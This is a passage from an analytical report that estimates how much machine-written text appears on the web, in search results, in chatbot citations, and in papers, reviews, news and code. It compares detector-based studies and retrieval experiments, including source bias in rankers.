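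On this rough accounting, the gap shrinks from 23 points to between 3 and 6, with about 13% for Pew and 16% to 19% for Visokay and colleagues. The remaining gap is unexplained, but two differences in method are obvious possible causes. Pew gave the detector all of a page's body text, which can include menus and footers, while Visokay and colleagues gave it only the extracted main text. They also set their cut-offs differently. Pew chose its value to match Pangram 3.3, a commercial model from the same company, while Visokay and colleagues set theirs on human texts from a test collection. Results differ even on old pages, where Pew flagged about 1% and Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of English-only pages. Either the text preparation or the cut-off could explain that difference.

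Pew ran Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 of its pages, from seven snapshots, and the overall shares were reasonably close to Open Pangram's. Visokay and colleagues used the newer Pangram 4 to check test collections and pages from before 2022, but not the 2026 pages that the 32.8% figure depends on. Running Pangram 4 on a few thousand of those 2026 pages, prepared in both ways, would probably settle most of the question.

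Until somebody does that, I would not average the two numbers, because they describe different sets of pages. Pew's is the better estimate for a random English page, including the many with little text. The 32.8% figure is more relevant to English pages with enough prose to be worth retrieving, but it is also more uncertain.

### Language, domain type and links

Averages for the whole web hide large differences between its parts. Visokay and colleagues estimate the following shares for August 2026.

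| Group of pages | Machine-written share |
| --- | --- |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |

English pages have a much higher machine-written share than pages in other languages, and the gap has grown from 0.6 percentage points in February 2023 to 15.8. The gap's exact size is uncertain because only one detector scored the non-English pages, and it misses most machine writing in other languages. Across the versions of the model that let error rates shift and the share change over time, the non-English estimate ranges from 13.3% to 18.4%, while the English estimate stays between 32.2% and 33.6%. English has the higher share in every version. The 17.0% figure for non-English pages pools all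 other languages, so it isn't an estimate for any single language, such as French or Japanese.

The share for bilingual pages has sped up most relative to its earlier growth, rising by 2.7 points a year until January 2025 and by 9.2 points a year afterwards. Many of these pages may be mostly in one language, since a German page with an English menu can be labeled bilingual.

Visokay and colleagues' levels differ from Pew's, but the differences between domain types agree well. In Pew's 2026 samples, the detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages and 4.59% of .org pages, a ratio of about two to one, and Visokay and colleagues found the same ratio. In both studies, .edu and .gov are far below the others, though Pew's samples had too few flagged pages in those two domains to show a trend. Its 0.76% for .gov is about five pages out of 669.

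Differences in language, length and centrality account for only a small part of the gap between .com and .gov. When Visokay and colleagues gave every domain type the same mix of all three, .com fell to 26.4% and .gov rose to 7.5%. The adjusted .gov figure relies heavily on the model's predictions for kinds of page that are rare or absent on government sites.

Centrality here means a domain's PageRank. The most central tier includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard. The least central tier holds 90% of all domains, mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. The machine-written share rises with each tier further from the centre, and adjusting for language, length and domain type changes no tier's share by more than 1.2 percentage points.

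The two least central tiers hold 70.5% of pages and account for 78.8% of the growth in the machine-written share since December 2021. The overall share rose by 21.7 points, of which 15.7 came from rising shares within these tiers and 1.4 from these tiers making up more of the web.

The top tier has about 4% of pages but 30% of the PageRank, averaged over all the snapshots. Weighting the tiers by PageRank approximates what someone who follows links at random would see. With this weighting, the machine-written share is roughly 16% to 21%, compared with 23.6% for all pages. The estimate is rough because the weights are averages since 2019 and the shares are from August 2026.

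Work by He and colleagues suggests that financial incentives help explain why the periphery has so much machine writing. They used a language model to sort sites by purpose, looked for signs such as advertisements, and found a clear financial incentive on 79.6% of mostly machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample and on 59.9% of the others. Plumbers, clinics and software firms use models to fill out their sites. Personal and organizational sites are rarely machine-written. An agent that looks up local tradespeople will therefore probably read much more machine-written text than one that reads government guidance, even if both read only English.

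### What the text is like

Some changes in web writing are visible without a detector. Pew found that on pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 11.2 in its 2026 samples. Constructions of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. People can pick up these habits from models, so the counts don't show what share of the web is machine-written, but they support the view that the share is rising.

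Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about what machine writing does to the web. They calculated a measure of each month's text, such as its average positivity, and checked whether it rose or fell with the machine-written share.

| Measure | Correlation with machine-written share | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
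| Share of factual claims that are false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Links to other sources | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Compressibility, a proxy for padding | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Similarity in style between pages | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the first two results are statistically significant. To measure similarity in meaning, the researchers used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, then compared pairs of texts. Machine-written pages scored 0.070 on average, 33% higher than the 0.053 for human pages, but both scores are low, meaning that two random pages from either group have little in common. The gap in sentiment is larger, with an average positivity score of 0.70 for machine-written pages and 0.34 for the rest.

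Neither result shows that the models cause the difference. Anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the machine-written share. Comparing machine-written and human-written pages directly avoids this problem, but the two groups contain different kinds of site. If machine-written pages more often advertise a business, as the data from He and colleagues suggest, they would be more cheerful and more alike even if people had written them.

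Dolezal and colleagues found no significant evidence that people meet false information more often as machine-written text spreads, or that individual writing styles are disappearing. In surveys of US adults that accompanied the study, though, 75% of respondents leaned towards agreeing with the first claim and 83% with the second.

The accuracy test was small, however. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 recruited fact-checkers each examined the claims from five pages. They therefore covered at most 250 pages over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month, so a moderate rise in errors could easily have gone unnoticed. The style measure compares three-letter sequences, a crude measure of a writer's voice. With 33 monthly values, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the 0.24 for style could reflect either no effect or a real one that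 the study was too small to confirm.

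## How much machine-written text reaches models through search

A model with a search tool reads only a few of the web's billions of pages, so the machine-written share of what it reads can be well above or below that of the whole web. Search engines and AI assistants choose those pages, and outsiders see only parts of the process, mainly the results an engine lists and the sources an assistant cites. Published measurements of the machine-written share of these results and sources range from 7% to 46%, depending on the assistant, the questions and how researchers count.

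### From the web to an answer

A search engine builds an index, a stored copy of the pages its crawler has fetched. Sites that block the crawler are missing from the index. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites with misinformation do. Blocking may therefore raise the machine-written share of the index. Search companies also remove spam, which probably lowers that share.

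For each query, the engine ranks the indexed pages. Rankings based on links favour sites that many others link to, which have relatively little machine-written text. A ranking program that gives higher scores to the style of language models moves more machine-written text towards the top. The assistant also affects what it reads by deciding whether to search, wording the queries and choosing which results to open. It then cites some of the pages it has read. Citation does not change what the model reads, but it affects the measurements because researchers usually see only the cited pages.

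The effect of any step fits in one number, w, which is a machine-written page's chance of getting through divided by a human-written page's chance. If m is the machine-written share before the step and e the share after it, then

e / (1 − e) = w · m / (1 − m)

Suppose m is 20%. Then e is 33% if machine-written pages are twice as likely as other pages to get through (w = 2), and 11% if they are half as likely (w = 0.5). The w values of successive steps multiply, so a ranking step with w = 2 and a selection step with w = 0.5 leave the share at 20%.

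The shares below describe only answers for which the assistant searched the web. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reports that most of ChatGPT's answers to free, logged-out users don't use search.

### Search results

Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 random wikiHow articles. They could classify 18,169 of the sites in the top 20 results, and 13.6% of these were mostly machine-written. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the others, with a median position of 12 against 11, and individual sites in the two groups appeared in the results about equally often.

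At least one mostly machine-written site was in the top ten results for 43.8% of the queries, and in the top 20 for 63.5%. Both figures are too low, because the detector misses text from newer models and because unclassified sites count as human-written. He and Govindan could not classify 40,877 of the 59,046 sites in the results.

An earlier pilot seems to show that search raises exposure to machine-written text. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) found that 9.84% of the sites in Bing's results for 2,000 how-to queries were mostly machine-written (the paper also gives 9.96%, which fits its counts). The share was 4.30% in a random sample from Common Crawl.

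However, the random sample goes back to 2020 and includes many sites that nobody has updated since before ChatGPT. Among its sites that Common Crawl first visited in 2024 or 2025, the share was 10.08%, almost the same as in the search results. The larger study has a similar problem, since its 13.6% is above the 7.3% for all its Common Crawl sites since 2020 but well below the 25.0% for sites new in the first half of 2025. So there is no good evidence that Bing favoured machine-written sites over human-written ones of the same age, though it mostly failed to filter them out.

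An old web address doesn't guarantee human writing either. Of the 2,470 mostly machine-written sites in Bing's results, 67.6% had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. About a third of these older addresses had been nearly empty or inactive before someone reused them. For example, the former address of a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Most of the others seem to be active sites that switched to machine writing. On 883 of them, the detector flagged 5.4% of pages from before ChatGPT's release as machine-written, and 65.3% of pages from after it. An operator who allows a model to read only long-established domains would still let many of these sites through.

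### Pages that chatbots cite

Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four assistants 712 questions about US politics, health and the environment. They extracted text from 19,154 of the 26,266 cited pages they collected, and the commercial detector Pangram classified 16% of these as machine-written. In *RAG Collapse*, a paper from the marketing agency Graphite, Druck and Smith (2026) report much higher shares for ChatGPT. They used a different detector, GPTZero, and counted every page it labelled as AI or mixed.

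| Source | Assistant | Questions | Machine-written share of cited pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Copilot | Politics, health, environment | 27.8% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Gemini | The same | 14.7% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Perplexity | The same | 9.4% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | ChatGPT | The same | 7.3% |
| Druck and Smith | ChatGPT | All, January 2026 | 38.9% |
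| Druck and Smith | ChatGPT | All, June 2026 | 42.7% |
| Druck and Smith | ChatGPT | Comparisons, January and June | 41.1%, then 45.8% |
| Druck and Smith | ChatGPT | Other open questions, January and June | 20.6%, then 27.5% |

The two studies' figures for ChatGPT differ by a factor of five, and the choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Druck and Smith asked ChatGPT 1,002 questions, 843 of which were requests to compare products, brands, places or the like, such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?" Marketers compete to appear in the answers to such questions, so they have a reason to publish many pages on them. The machine-written share was about half as high for the remaining questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding.

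Questions about politics, health and the environment lead assistants to more official sources. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, the 25 most-cited domains, which include Wikipedia and many government and scientific sites, received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the machine-written pages. The 35 domains with the most machine-written pages supplied about a quarter of them. Two-thirds of the 1,754 domains with any machine-written pages had exactly one.

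The denominators differ too. The 7.3% for ChatGPT is 765 machine-written pages out of all 10,453 that it cited, including those without readable text. If the researchers could read 73% of ChatGPT's pages, the average rate, then about 10% of the readable pages were machine-written. That is half the lowest figure from Druck and Smith. Differences between the detectors probably don't explain the remaining gap, because when Allaham and Diakopoulos ran both on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, Pangram flagged 72 and GPTZero flagged 73.

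If models wrote all 105 articles, Pangram missed 31% of them. With that miss rate and no false positives, the overall 16% would become about 23%.

The figures from Druck and Smith also understate how fast ChatGPT's share rose. Between January and June it increased by 4.7 points on comparisons and 6.9 points on other questions, but by only 3.8 points overall. The overall increase was smaller because other questions, which have the lower share, supplied more of the cited pages in June than in January. With the two groups weighted equally, the share rose from 30.9% to 36.7%.

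The trend may have changed since. Southern reports that by October 2026, government health sites, research sites and regulators had risen among ChatGPT's most-cited US sources, while explainer sites had fallen. Government sites have some of the lowest shares of machine-written text on the web, so this shift would tend to reduce how much of it ChatGPT reads.

### An experiment with a controlled pool

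Field measurements can't show how much each step contributes, because nobody outside the companies knows which pages were available. Yu and colleagues therefore built their own pool of pages. They started with ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a standard search dataset, and added one machine-written page per round for 20 rounds. In each round, one of two rankers, either BM25 (a standard keyword method) or the small language model GPT-5-nano, chose the top ten pages. GPT-5-nano then answered the question from those pages, with citations.

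Yu and colleagues ran the experiment with two kinds of added page. They made polished articles by telling a model to act as a search-optimization specialist, combine several of the original pages and include their distinctive keywords. They made false pages by having a model draft clickbait without seeing the originals, then replace names and numbers with plausible wrong ones.

| Machine-written share of the pool | Polished: top ten, keyword ranker | Polished: top ten, model ranker | Polished: citations, keyword ranker | False: top ten, keyword ranker | False: citations, keyword ranker |
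| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 56% | 14% | 0% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 77% | 24% | 0.1% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 87% | 19% | 0.5% |

By the last round, each question had 20 machine-written pages and 10 originals competing for the top ten places. With polished articles and the keyword ranker, about 8.1 of the machine-written pages (40%) and 1.9 of the originals (19%) reached the top ten. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a w of about 2.1 for the ranking step. With false pages, about 1.9 of the 20 machine-written pages and 8.1 of the 10 originals got in, so w was about 0.12. With the model ranker, false pages stayed below 0.1% of the top ten in every round.

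The same ranker can favour machine-written pages or reject them, depending on how they were produced. The polished articles had large advantages because they used the originals' keywords and could each combine the useful parts of several pages. The false pages were written without access to the originals, so they may have ranked low because they matched the question poorly, not because they contained errors. A copy of a good page with one number changed would be a harder test for the ranker.

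As polished articles came to dominate the search results, answer accuracy stayed between 67.7% and 69.5% with the keyword ranker and between 68.4% and 70.9% with the model ranker. Accuracy mostly did not improve, even though 66.8% of the polished articles contained the right answer, compared with 51.7% of the originals.

With false pages and the keyword ranker, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. Yu and colleagues attribute this drop to the false pages, but it is hard to distinguish from noise. With the model ranker, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.6% in one round and rose to 69.0% in a later one, although almost no false pages reached the top ten in either round.

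The citation columns show that citation share is a poor substitute for exposure share. At a pool share of 33%, polished articles made up 43% of what the model read and 56% of what it cited. False pages made up as much as 24% of what it read but almost none of what it cited, so an audit of citations would have missed nearly all of them.

The experiment is better evidence about mechanisms than about the size of the effect on the real web. Each pool had at most 30 pages, all about the question, whereas a search engine chooses from a huge index and can also use links and a site's reputation.

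### Source bias

Some search systems rank machine-written text above human-written text even when both have the same meaning. Researchers call this source bias. To isolate it, they have a language model rewrite each passage in a collection without changing its content, mix the two versions and see which ranks higher.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 datasets in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. A neural retriever turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how well the lists match. The researchers scored the top five results by subtracting the machine-written share from the human share, weighting the result at rank i by 1/log₂(1 + i) so that higher places count more. The score runs from −1 (all machine-written) to 1 (all human).

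Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on queries paired with passages that annotators had marked as relevant. All 70 of their scores were negative, 61 of them significantly so. The median was −0.079, which corresponds to a top five that is about 54% machine-written. The most extreme score, −0.340, corresponds to 67%. The other eight retrievers had no consistent preference, and one of them, SimCSE, favoured human text on 13 of the 14 datasets.

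Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- **Shared architecture.** Neural retrievers and text generators are built from similar language models, so a retriever may handle generated text more easily. But the retrievers without a consistent preference are neural models as well, so a similar design can't be a sufficient cause.
- **Predictable wording.** Machine-written text has low perplexity, and retrievers may prefer predictable text. Huang and colleagues did find that passages with lower perplexity scored higher, but across 57.6 million query–passage pairs the correlation was only −0.02 to −0.03. Perplexity alone therefore accounts for about a tenth of a percent of the variation in scores, or less.
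- **Artefacts of relevance training.** In MS MARCO, which is also a common training set, passages marked as relevant are more predictable and use slightly rarer words than the rest. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to separate relevant passages from others can pick up these surface features as a shortcut, then apply it to machine-written text.

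The training explanation has the best support because Huang and colleagues tested it with an experiment. They took three retrievers that had learned without relevance labels and trained them further on MS MARCO. SimCSE's score on that dataset fell from 0.384 to −0.053, where a negative score means a preference for machine-written text. Across the three retrievers and 14 datasets, 34 of the 42 scores moved towards machine-written text. The other eight started negative and moved closer to zero, so relevance training doesn't always strengthen an existing preference.

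The researchers also found that, in the lists of numbers the retriever uses to represent passages, the average difference between relevant and other passages points in much the same direction as the average difference between machine and human versions. Removing the component in that direction at search time reduced the bias, as did choosing training examples with more balanced surface features. In this account, predictable wording is still one of several cues the retriever learns in training.

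Keyword search instead scores a page by the query words it contains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, tested four keyword methods on eight datasets. With human-written queries, all 32 combinations of method and dataset favoured human text, though one only negligibly. When GPT-4 reworded the queries, this preference shrank in every combination and reversed in 16.

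Their explanation is that people and models choose different words. In one of the four methods, a document d gets the following score for a query q:

score(q, d) = Σ log P(w | d), summed over the words w in q

P(w | d) is the probability of the word w under a simple model of the document. On average, scores are highest for a collection that uses words with the same frequencies as the queries do. Someone who types "small car" will tend to match pages that repeat "small", as human writers often do, while models vary their synonyms more. The gap in word frequencies correlated with the strength of the preference at 0.93 to 0.96 for the four methods. Agents write their own queries, so as they do more of the searching, keyword systems will lose much of their preference for human text.

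Source bias alone is too small to explain the results of Yu and colleagues. When half of their pool was machine-written, 68% to 76% of the top ten results were machine-written, whereas for a typical biased retriever the figure is about 54% of the top five. Their keyword ranker also belongs to a family that usually ranks human text higher than machine text when people write the queries, as they did here. Most of the increase must therefore come from the content of the polished articles and their keywords.

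A model's own writing may have a further advantage. In one of Druck and Smith's simulations, a model answered a question, expanded an answer into an article and added the article to the pool for the next round. The search tool retrieved these articles more often than their share of the pool would predict, possibly because each was an expanded answer to the exact question being searched. The model also cited its own articles disproportionately, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

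### Grokipedia

Exposure to a machine-written source can rise and fall quickly, as it did with Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. At the launch, Paoli (2025) reported in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source* that the chatbot Grok writes Grokipedia's articles, partly from Wikipedia material.

AI assistants soon began to cite Grokipedia. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, counted 356,200 citations of it in the AI answers tracked by Ahrefs, a marketing-software company. Most were from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had 24.9 million citations, about 70 times as many, but it also had an estimated 1,615 times as much traffic from search. Relative to search traffic, Grokipedia therefore received about 23 times as many AI citations as Wikipedia.

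Storyboard18, a news site, cites an estimate from the marketing firm Profound that Grokipedia made up only 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. Use varied greatly between assistants. The same report gives about 8,600 answers that referred to Grokipedia from Gemini, 7,700 from Copilot and two from Perplexity.

Google doesn't penalize pages simply because a model wrote them. According to its guidelines for the people who rate search results, quoted in SISTRIX's *Google vs. AI Content*, generative tools can produce both high- and low-quality content. Grokipedia climbed quickly in Google's rankings until January 2026, then fell. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) reported early signs that its visibility in ChatGPT was declining too. The analytics company Peec AI found that ChatGPT, AI Mode and Google's AI Overviews all cited the site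 less as it lost visibility in Google. The decline was continuing in April, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility*.

The timing suggests that these assistants depend on Google's ranking, and other sites followed the same pattern. *Are Citations in AI Search Affected by Google Organic Visibility Changes?* (lilyraynyc) covers 11 sites whose Google traffic fell by an average of 26.7% between January 20 and February 16, 2026. Their citations fell by 27.8% in ChatGPT and 23.8% in AI Mode, but by only 2.9% in Perplexity, which probably relies on other search services. The sample is small, but the smaller drop in Perplexity makes it less likely that the sites lost citations because they became less relevant to users' questions.

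This dependence can be reconciled with Ahrefs' *Only 12% of AI Cited URLs Rank in Google’s Top 10*, a 2025 study that compared assistants' citations with Google's results for the user's original prompt. Assistants may turn the prompt into queries of their own, and a page can rank high for one of those queries without ranking at all for the words the user typed. Typing users' questions into a search engine would then be a poor way to measure what an assistant reads.

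Grok approves the edits to Grokipedia, and a Tow Center analysis found that it had also come to submit more than three-quarters of the suggested edits, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Techdirt reported in August 2026, drawing on an investigation by Lawfare, that Grokipedia had accepted essentially no edits since April. Its article on SpaceX didn't mention the company's June 12 stock market listing, although several users had submitted it, so an assistant that relied on that article over the summer would have had outdated information.

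## Machine-written documents and code

Many deployed models read files that somebody gives them directly, such as submitted papers, job applications, news feeds and code repositories. The machine-written share of these files depends on who writes them and with what tools, not on search rankings. It varies widely even within one kind of file.

### Papers and peer reviews

A review assistant is a model that reads a submitted paper, and sometimes its human reviews, and drafts comments or a score. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured machine writing in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* by running the commercial detector Originality.AI on 7,251 research articles, letters and invited commentaries from January 2022 to March 2025. An article was flagged if the detector gave at least even odds that more than 10%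 of its text was AI-generated. Over the whole period, 2.7% of articles were flagged, but the monthly share rose from zero in the first month to 11.3% in the last. The share was higher for invited commentaries (6.7%) than for original research (2.2%).

False positives explain little of the rise, since the detector flagged at most 2.2% of articles in any month before generative tools became popular. Missed articles are a bigger concern, because the detector flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors disclosed that a language model had helped with the writing. If it detects 40% of all such articles and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the correction formula puts the March 2025 share at (0.113 − 0.01) / (0.40 − 0.01), or about 26%. This estimate of the share written with any help from a model is very rough, because 15 cases are few and some of those authors may have used a model for only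 a sentence or two. Disclosures can't replace the detector, since only six of the 195 flagged articles had one.

Review assistants read submissions, which may contain more machine writing than published papers. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a large AI conference, rejected 178 submissions to its 2026 position paper track, or 18.4%, without review because they contained substantial AI-generated text. The organisers ran Pangram on short stretches of each paper and rejected those with a large fraction flagged, so the 18.4% leaves out papers with only a few machine-written paragraphs. Position papers, like invited commentaries, argue for a view, so the share may be lower for ordinary research papers.

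Some assistants also read reviews, for example to summarize them for an editor. Pangram's makers estimated that about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, another AI conference, were fully AI-generated (cited in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, 2026). This number depends heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 ICLR papers. EditLens, from Pangram's makers, classified 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, 32% as human reviews refined by a model, and 44% as human. Sem-Detect, which compares texts by meaning, put 5%, 61% and 34% in the same categories. EditLens's share of fully generated reviews was about five times Sem-Detect's, but both detectors found some machine involvement in more than half of the reviews (56% and 66%).

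Complaints from authors offer a partial check on Pangram's accuracy. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) searched 159,775 author comments from ICLR 2026 and found 58 cases in which authors accused a specific review of being AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews fully AI-generated and two fully human. Pangram therefore seems to catch blatant cases, though some authors may have run a detector themselves before complaining. The complaints can't show how many of the other reviews Pangram flagged were written by a person and polished by a model.

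A refined review expresses a person's judgement in a model's wording, while a generated one may contain no human judgement. This difference could matter a great deal for a review assistant. The relevant share of reviews is above half if the wording affects the assistant, but between 5% and 24% if only the judgement does.

### News

For a model that summarizes news articles, the best measurement is *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, by Russell and colleagues, which covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The AI-text detector Pangram labelled about 9% of them as at least partly machine-written: 5.2% as AI-generated and 4.0% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human and others machine-written. An outside evaluation found that Pangram had a false-positive rate of 0.08%. At that rate, only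 about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be mistakes.

The share that a summarizer meets depends on which newspapers and topics it follows.

| Group of articles | AI-generated or mixed |
| --- | --- |
| Newspapers with circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| English | 8.0% |
| Other languages | 31.0% |
| Weather reports from one owner, Advance Publications | 81% |
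| News in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* | 0.7% |
| Opinion articles in the same three papers | 4.5% |

Most of the non-English articles with AI use are in Spanish. To test whether the detector was reacting to machine translation, Russell and colleagues used a model to translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. The detector's scores fell by 13% on average, so translation is more likely to hide machine writing than to be mistaken for it.

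In the study's factuality analysis, 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated contained hallucinated claims, and such articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain them as human-written ones. Even a summarizer that accurately summarizes these articles would repeat some of these claims. Readers get little warning, since only 7 of 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand disclosed any use of AI.

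### Job applications and company text

The figures for science and news don't carry over to job applications. Employers' screening tools read unpublished CVs and cover letters from applicants, whose habits and incentives differ from those of scientists and journalists. CVs are also hard to classify as human-written or machine-written because they consist largely of lists and fragments, which studies of the web usually filter out before running a detector.

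An employer is well placed, however, to measure its own share of machine-written applications. It could run a detector on applications from before 2022 and on ones that current models write for the same jobs, then use the resulting error rates to correct the flagged share for each type of job. A single figure for all applicants would be less useful, since applicants for office jobs may use models far more than applicants for van-driving jobs.

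The public part of company text is easier to sample. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for .com pages was 29.5%, but those pages include much besides company pages and leave out contracts, internal reports and most emails. A summarizer that covers official filings may read machine-written accounts of them instead of the originals. When Anthropic amended the registration statement for its planned share offering, the Chinese financial site 金融界 covered it in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which carried a notice that AI had generated it from third-party data.

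### Why code is harder to classify than prose

Detectors of machine-written prose rely on choices of wording, and code offers fewer such choices. The programming language fixes the syntax, the project sets naming conventions, and automatic formatters remove many of the remaining differences in layout. Much human code is also very predictable.

Researchers therefore often look at a project's history instead. Developers save changes in commits, each with a short message, and propose them to a project in pull requests, which can contain several commits. Many coding agents leave a signature in this history, such as a line naming the agent as co-author.

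Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested how well agent-written commits can be detected without signatures. They used signatures to label 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established repositories, removed the signatures, and trained detectors to recover the labels in repositories not used for training. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random agent commit as more likely to be agent-written than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

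The best detectors reached 0.859, and one of them read only the commit message. The same method reached 0.716 when it read only the code change. Length helps identify Claude Code's messages, which have a median of 73 words in a typical repository, against 10 for people. When the researchers compared commits of similar size, one detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543. Someone sorting the files in a repository by author lacks most of this signal, because a file has no commit message.

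Agent commits were also rare, at 5.9% of the test set, so even a decent ranking produced many false alarms. Out of 10,000 commits, 590 would come from agents. The best detector would flag about 880, but only about 290 of those would be agent commits. The true result is probably somewhat better, since the "human" group includes any agent commits without a signature and could include commits by OpenAI's Codex, which the labelling rules couldn't identify.

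### Classifying functions

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, classified individual Python functions as human-written or machine-written. They took functions that people wrote in 2018, had one language model describe each in English, and had a second model write a new function from the description. They added some human-written functions from 2022 and 2024 because coding styles change. A classifier trained on this collection reached an AUC of 0.964 on examples not used in training.

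They then applied it to 31 million functions from GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. By December 2024, models had written an estimated 30.1% of new Python functions by US contributors. The shares for Germany, France and India were between 21% and 25%, and those for Russia and China were 15.4% and 11.7%. Newcomers to GitHub in the US used AI for 41% of their code, and the most experienced developers for 28%.

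This method can find code pasted from a chatbot, which leaves no signature. But the AUC of 0.964 comes from complete functions, each with a single known author. Real commits mix generated, edited and human lines. A classifier's AUC on them is probably closer to the 0.716 that Horikawa and colleagues found for code changes, although errors in their labels would lower that figure.

Human coding has changed too. Between 2020 and 2026, commits without agent signatures began to change more lines per file and use a larger vocabulary. A classifier that learned human style mostly from 2018 code could mistake some of this for machine writing. The estimates also end just as coding agents were arriving, so they cover the period of chatbots and autocompletion.

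### Counting signatures

Signatures are easy to count, but each kind reveals only some agents. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for agents' own accounts, phrases in commit messages, tags on developers' names, and configuration files. In data up to autumn 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching only for its account would have found 28,154 of them (3.3%).

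A census of agent-written code that counts only commits or only pull requests will get both the total and the ranking of agents wrong. Khosravani and Mockus found 843 Codex commits in their own data, but a separate dataset they used for comparison contains 814,522 pull requests by Codex and only 5,137 by Claude Code. Claude Code usually commits directly, while Codex usually works through pull requests, whose commits are often squashed into one when a project merges them, removing the agent's signature.

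Signatures also depend on settings. Claude Code's users can replace its signature with any text, and the default for naming Copilot as a co-author in a popular code editor changed in three consecutive releases. Such changes can make the data jump or dip even when developers work as before. Signatures can also overcount machine-written code, because a co-author line marks the whole commit even if a person wrote most of it.

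The newest counts are much higher than those from 2025. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 started with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. The figures come from GitHub's annual Octoverse report, which calls them a minimum because they include only detectable agents. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), a tracker of public repositories, found agent marks on 32.5% of the pull requests it sampled up to late September. GitHub's figure may be higher because the company can use internal data that an outside tracker doesn't have.

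GitHub's own figures suggest that the true share of pull requests opened by agents is well above the detected share. Detected agents opened 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Their share rose from 17% to 40%, so the total number of pull requests grew from about 108 million to as many as 275 million. Pull requests without a detected agent therefore rose from about 90 million to as many as 165 million in six months. New users and ordinary automation could explain some of that growth, but undetected agents probably caused much of it.

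*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sign in the size of commits. In older projects, the median commit classified as human adds 10 lines. In projects created after August 2025, it adds 29, which is closer to the 42 lines of a typical AI-assisted commit in those newer projects. Robbes and colleagues consider it implausible that people suddenly began writing so much more per commit, and suspect that many of these commits are unsigned agent work.

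### Company statements

Companies can measure code that outsiders can't see, but each defines its figure differently. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) contrasts this with a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools. The 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. According to 金融界, Anthropic reported in a filing that Claude accounted for over 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026.

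These percentages could differ even if everyone worked the same way. One company may count a line that an engineer accepted from autocompletion, while another counts only what an agent wrote by itself. Measuring by lines also gives more weight to bulky, routine code. If an agent writes 900 lines of tests and an engineer writes the 100 lines those tests cover, the agent has written 90% of the code.

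| Source | What it counts | Period | Machine share |
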